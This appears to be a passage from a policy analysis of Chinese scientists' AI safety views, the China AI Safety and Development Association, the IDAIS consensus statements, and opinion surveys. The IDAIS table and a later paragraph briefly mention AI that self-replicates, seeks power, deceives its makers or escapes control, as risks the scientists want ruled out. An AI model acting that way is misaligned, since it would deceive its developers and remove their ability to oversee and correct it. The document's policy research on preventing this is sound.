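Xiao Qian has emphasized different things to different audiences. In April 2025, as deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, she argued on the website China-US Focus that China and the US should rebuild trust to deal with "the existential risks of AI". In *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026), which she wrote for the state broadcaster CGTN as vice dean of Xue's institute, she praised China's initiatives one by one and said that for many developing countries, uses of AI in health or farming were more immediate than debates over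 frontier models. The two views are compatible and may both be sincere, but either article alone would give a reader a poor idea of her priorities.

Public speech in China is constrained, so praise for official policy is weak evidence of anyone's private opinion. A warning about extinction is better evidence, because no official text requires it and a scientist who only wanted to please officials could leave it out. But a scientist can give one fairly safely, because it does not require criticizing any Chinese leader, company or regulation. None of the warnings above mentions a Chinese model that its developer should have held back.

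The scientists also disagree with each other, which suggests that they aren't reciting a set line. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, noted that at the conference where Yao spoke of elimination, Gao Wen said human-level AI was a distant possibility. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory sided with Yao and wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. But these are all prominent people, and their speeches don't show how many ordinary Chinese researchers agree with them.

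### How CnAISDA came about

Many of the same people are behind the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, called for a Chinese safety institute at a conference in July 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* Over the following months, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai tried to become that institute, and websites claiming to represent it appeared.

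CnAISDA debuted publicly on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit. MIRI gives June 2025 as its founding date, but Singer and colleagues and CnAISDA's host university both say February. MIRI may have used the publication date of the Carnegie paper by Singer and colleagues, which it cites and which appeared on 16 June. The name is older than the organisation. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) found a website with the same Chinese name from September 2024 or earlier, and Zeng showed a similar name on a slide at the UN in September 2024.

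CnAISDA has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, two bodies under the industry ministry

The China AI Development and Safety Association's main task is to represent China in talks with other countries' safety institutes. Tsinghua University's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) says the association's members set it up with the government's support, and Elmgren and colleagues add that an official of China's economic planning commission has publicly confirmed that support. Neither account makes clear which part of the government the association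 answers to.

The British institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Both it and its American counterpart are government bodies that test models themselves. In June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and it used Tsinghua's address and telephone number. Elmgren and colleagues still found no dedicated staff or budget that October. Some CnAISDA members test models, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory did for its frontier framework, but they do so in their own names, and several began such work before CnAISDA existed.

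Singer and colleagues think this design makes political sense, because the government could raise the standing of several rival institutions without choosing a winner. France, Canada and India also built networks out of existing bodies. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* is more critical. It calls CnAISDA a loose network without a secretariat or executive body, and suggests that the government may not have decided what it wants. The two readings are compatible, since an undecided government has good reason to avoid picking a winner.

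CnAISDA's name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese (人工智能发展与安全研究网络). The proposals it presented in Paris differ more importantly between the two languages. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version, which Chinese officials would read, calls only for early warning (预警) of such systems and omits "thresholds", the word that comes closest to the Seoul commitments. Both versions still go further than China's government texts by calling for scientific agreement on red lines and for the means to stop dangerous models from spreading.

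By July 2026 CnAISDA was describing a somewhat wider role. It held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. According to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), Yao presented his team's work on automated testing of frontier models, and CnAISDA said it would continue advancing research on such tests and promoting safety standards. CnAISDA's members did the research, so the meeting doesn't show that CnAISDA had gained any capacity of its own.

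Foreign governments also limit Chinese participation in international AI safety work. The international network of safety institutes left China out, although some Chinese experts attended parts of its first meeting as individuals. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts trade in technology. American laboratories can still talk to the academy, but they would probably seek legal advice before running a joint test with it.

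### What scientists ask for together with foreigners

Chinese scientists have made their most specific demands in statements written with foreign colleagues. The main series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley. The group has met five times, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

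IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the Beijing meeting of March 2024, warned of catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes". Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, signed it along with the academics. The statement from Venice later that year, carried in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, added ways of enforcing the red lines. In Shanghai in July 2025, IDAIS called again for red lines and for research on AI that is safe by design, Concordia AI reported.

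The London statement of April 2026 is the most detailed. Its signatories expected that within a year, people with very few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They judged biological misuse to be "not far behind" and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

| What the scientists ask for | Where | Closest Chinese official position |
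|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety | paper by Yao, Xue, Bengio, Hinton and others, 2023 | more safety research, with no share specified |
| No AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power or deceives its makers | IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | AI under human control; advisory lists of risks |
| Developers show their own government that a system won't cross a red line; access to markets depends on compliance | IDAIS, Venice, 2024 | compulsory filing, which covers content |
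| Legally binding thresholds for hacking ability that trigger tests and delay release | IDAIS, London, 2026 | no threshold |
| Hazardous biological knowledge filtered out of the training data of open-weight models | IDAIS, London, 2026 | support for open source, with general safety guidelines |

The last two rows matter most because Chinese companies would have to give something up. The signatories wrote that delay is particularly important for frontier open-weight models, whose release Chinese officials count as part of AI for good. The people around CnAISDA disagree on this subject. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who announced CnAISDA abroad, disagreed with Bengio in 2025, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find.

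The London demands also circulated in China. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤：防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in Chinese and English, including the call for a legal compact (法律契约) rather than voluntary promises alone. A leading state university was willing to publish a demand that the government has not accepted, though only as a notice on an institute's website.

A second kind of joint work stays closer to the official line. The World Internet Conference is a Chinese-led organisation that grew out of an annual event in Wuzhen. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, led its AI safety programme, which published a report in November 2025. Contributors included Alibaba, Tencent, MiniMax, state media websites and academics from Britain, Germany and Brazil, but the writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions.

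The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a system centred on the UN and criticises export controls, as Chinese officials do. It goes further than they do by recommending lessons from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines inspections with technical help, from the World Trade Organization's binding dispute settlement, and from the rules that oblige governments to report epidemics. No Chinese government text on AI offers to accept foreign inspections. But the paper draws only general lessons from these models, which falls well short of inviting outsiders to inspect a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek.

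The report's main statistic is a rise in AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whose monitor finds incidents through news reports. Part of the increase must therefore reflect how much more journalists now write about AI.

Sixteen Chinese science and technology organisations, among them the Chinese Association for AI, issued an initiative in 2026 calling for an open and fair system of governance that improves livelihoods, prevents risks and builds consensus. The most specific concerns in Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* came from Cui Yong, a Tsinghua professor, who mentioned responsibility for what agents decide, telecom fraud, and data leaking across borders when agents connect to one another. That account does not mention loss of control or thresholds.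 Chinese scientists seem to be bolder when they sign as individuals alongside foreigners than when their organisations speak for them at home.

### What surveys find

Polls show that Chinese people are among the most optimistic in the world about AI. In spring 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked about 24,000 adults in 32 countries whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. Two years earlier the figures were 78% and 35%, so optimism had grown by about the same amount in both countries.

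Ipsos recruits online and warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. A programmer in Hangzhou is much more likely to be on the panel than a farmer in Gansu, and may have more to gain from AI. Respondents may also think of shopping and translation apps when they answer the question, and someone can value those while fearing what a much stronger system might do.

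For the 2019 World Risk Poll, interviewers asked people in more than 140 countries whether machines that can think and make decisions would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In China, 59% expected help and 9% expected harm, while in North America 47% expected harm. The gap is too wide for sampling alone to explain, but the poll predates ChatGPT, and respondents could have taken "harm" to mean either lost jobs or a catastrophe.

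Chinese respondents may also overstate their optimism out of caution. In an experiment published in 2024 by the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, more than 90% of Chinese respondents expressed support for the Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did when the method hid individual answers. A question about AI is less dangerous than one about the Party, but the government has made AI a national priority, and some respondents may prefer to sound loyal. Indonesians and Thais were almost as optimistic as the Chinese in the Ipsos poll, which suggests that fear of the authorities is at most part of the explanation. People may be more optimistic in countries where incomes have risen as technology has advanced.

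People who are optimistic about AI can also want it regulated. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and a Beijing centre that Zeng leads then surveyed more than 500 people in China about it. Roughly a quarter supported the pause, while over 90% wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model in public use. Zeng had signed the letter himself, and the respondents were not a representative sample of the public or of AI researchers. People who answer a survey from an AI ethics centre probably care more about the subject than most.

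There is even less evidence about Chinese AI researchers as a group. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast was 28 years among researchers from China and 76 among those from the United States. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese experts have always thought such systems were far off, but the Chinese group was small, some of its members may have worked abroad, and the field has changed greatly since. The headline estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5%, but it combines answers from researchers in all countries. We cannot tell from these surveys whether most of Yao's Chinese colleagues share his concern or only a minority do.

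### Did the experts change the official wording?

The best evidence of influence is the phrase about human control, which appears in the 2021 norms of Xue's committee and again, almost unchanged, in Xi's Initiative. Sheehan also compares the official statements with the scientists' warnings, which generally came first. Gao's paper on catastrophic risks appeared in 2021 and Yao began speaking out more often in early 2023, both before the Initiative and the Third Plenum's call for oversight.

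Experts also advise China's top leaders directly. In April 2025 the computer scientist Zheng Nanning lectured at a Politburo study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. In a 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi called for nearly the same three measures and also mentioned loss of control. Zheng warned publicly in July 2025 that self-improving AI could escape control, but it is not publicly known whether he told the Politburo the same thing.

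The order of events has other possible explanations. ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit drew the attention of both scientists and officials, so both groups could have been responding to the same news. Diplomats also used similar language early on. At the Security Council meeting in July 2023 where Zeng spoke of extinction, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and said that risks beyond human control must not occur. Zeng may have influenced him, or the foreign ministry may have welcomed a scientist whose message suited its own.

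Sceptics argue that these experts are allowed to speak but have little power. Singer and colleagues think the experts' concern is genuine, but judge that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. Elmgren and colleagues found that it had taken little substantive action, and that frontier safety came second to development and growth. Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. A scientist who accepts that order of priorities can warn about extinction without impeding development.

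Ideas can also lose content as they move up from scholars to officials. In 2024 Xue led the drafting of a paper that described AI safety as a "global public good". Sheehan explains that Xue and the other drafters wanted governments to pay for tools that assess risk and to share them widely. Two years later, Xue wrote about public goods in People's Daily, but this time the subject was what China supplies to the world. "Public goods" is a long-standing phrase in Chinese diplomacy, so the scholars may have borrowed it from officials, hoping to attach safety research to something the leadership already liked.

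Officials have so far taken up the experts' language more readily than their demands. They adopted the terms "human control", "early warning" and "loss of control", which cost companies almost nothing, but left out thresholds, compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities and delays to open-weight releases. This is evidence against the experts having strong influence, though they may still have some. Singer and colleagues expect that a major AI accident could quickly shift the leadership's attention from promoting innovation to managing risk. Officials would then need people who already know how to test a frontier model, and several of the institutions behind CnAISDA have them.
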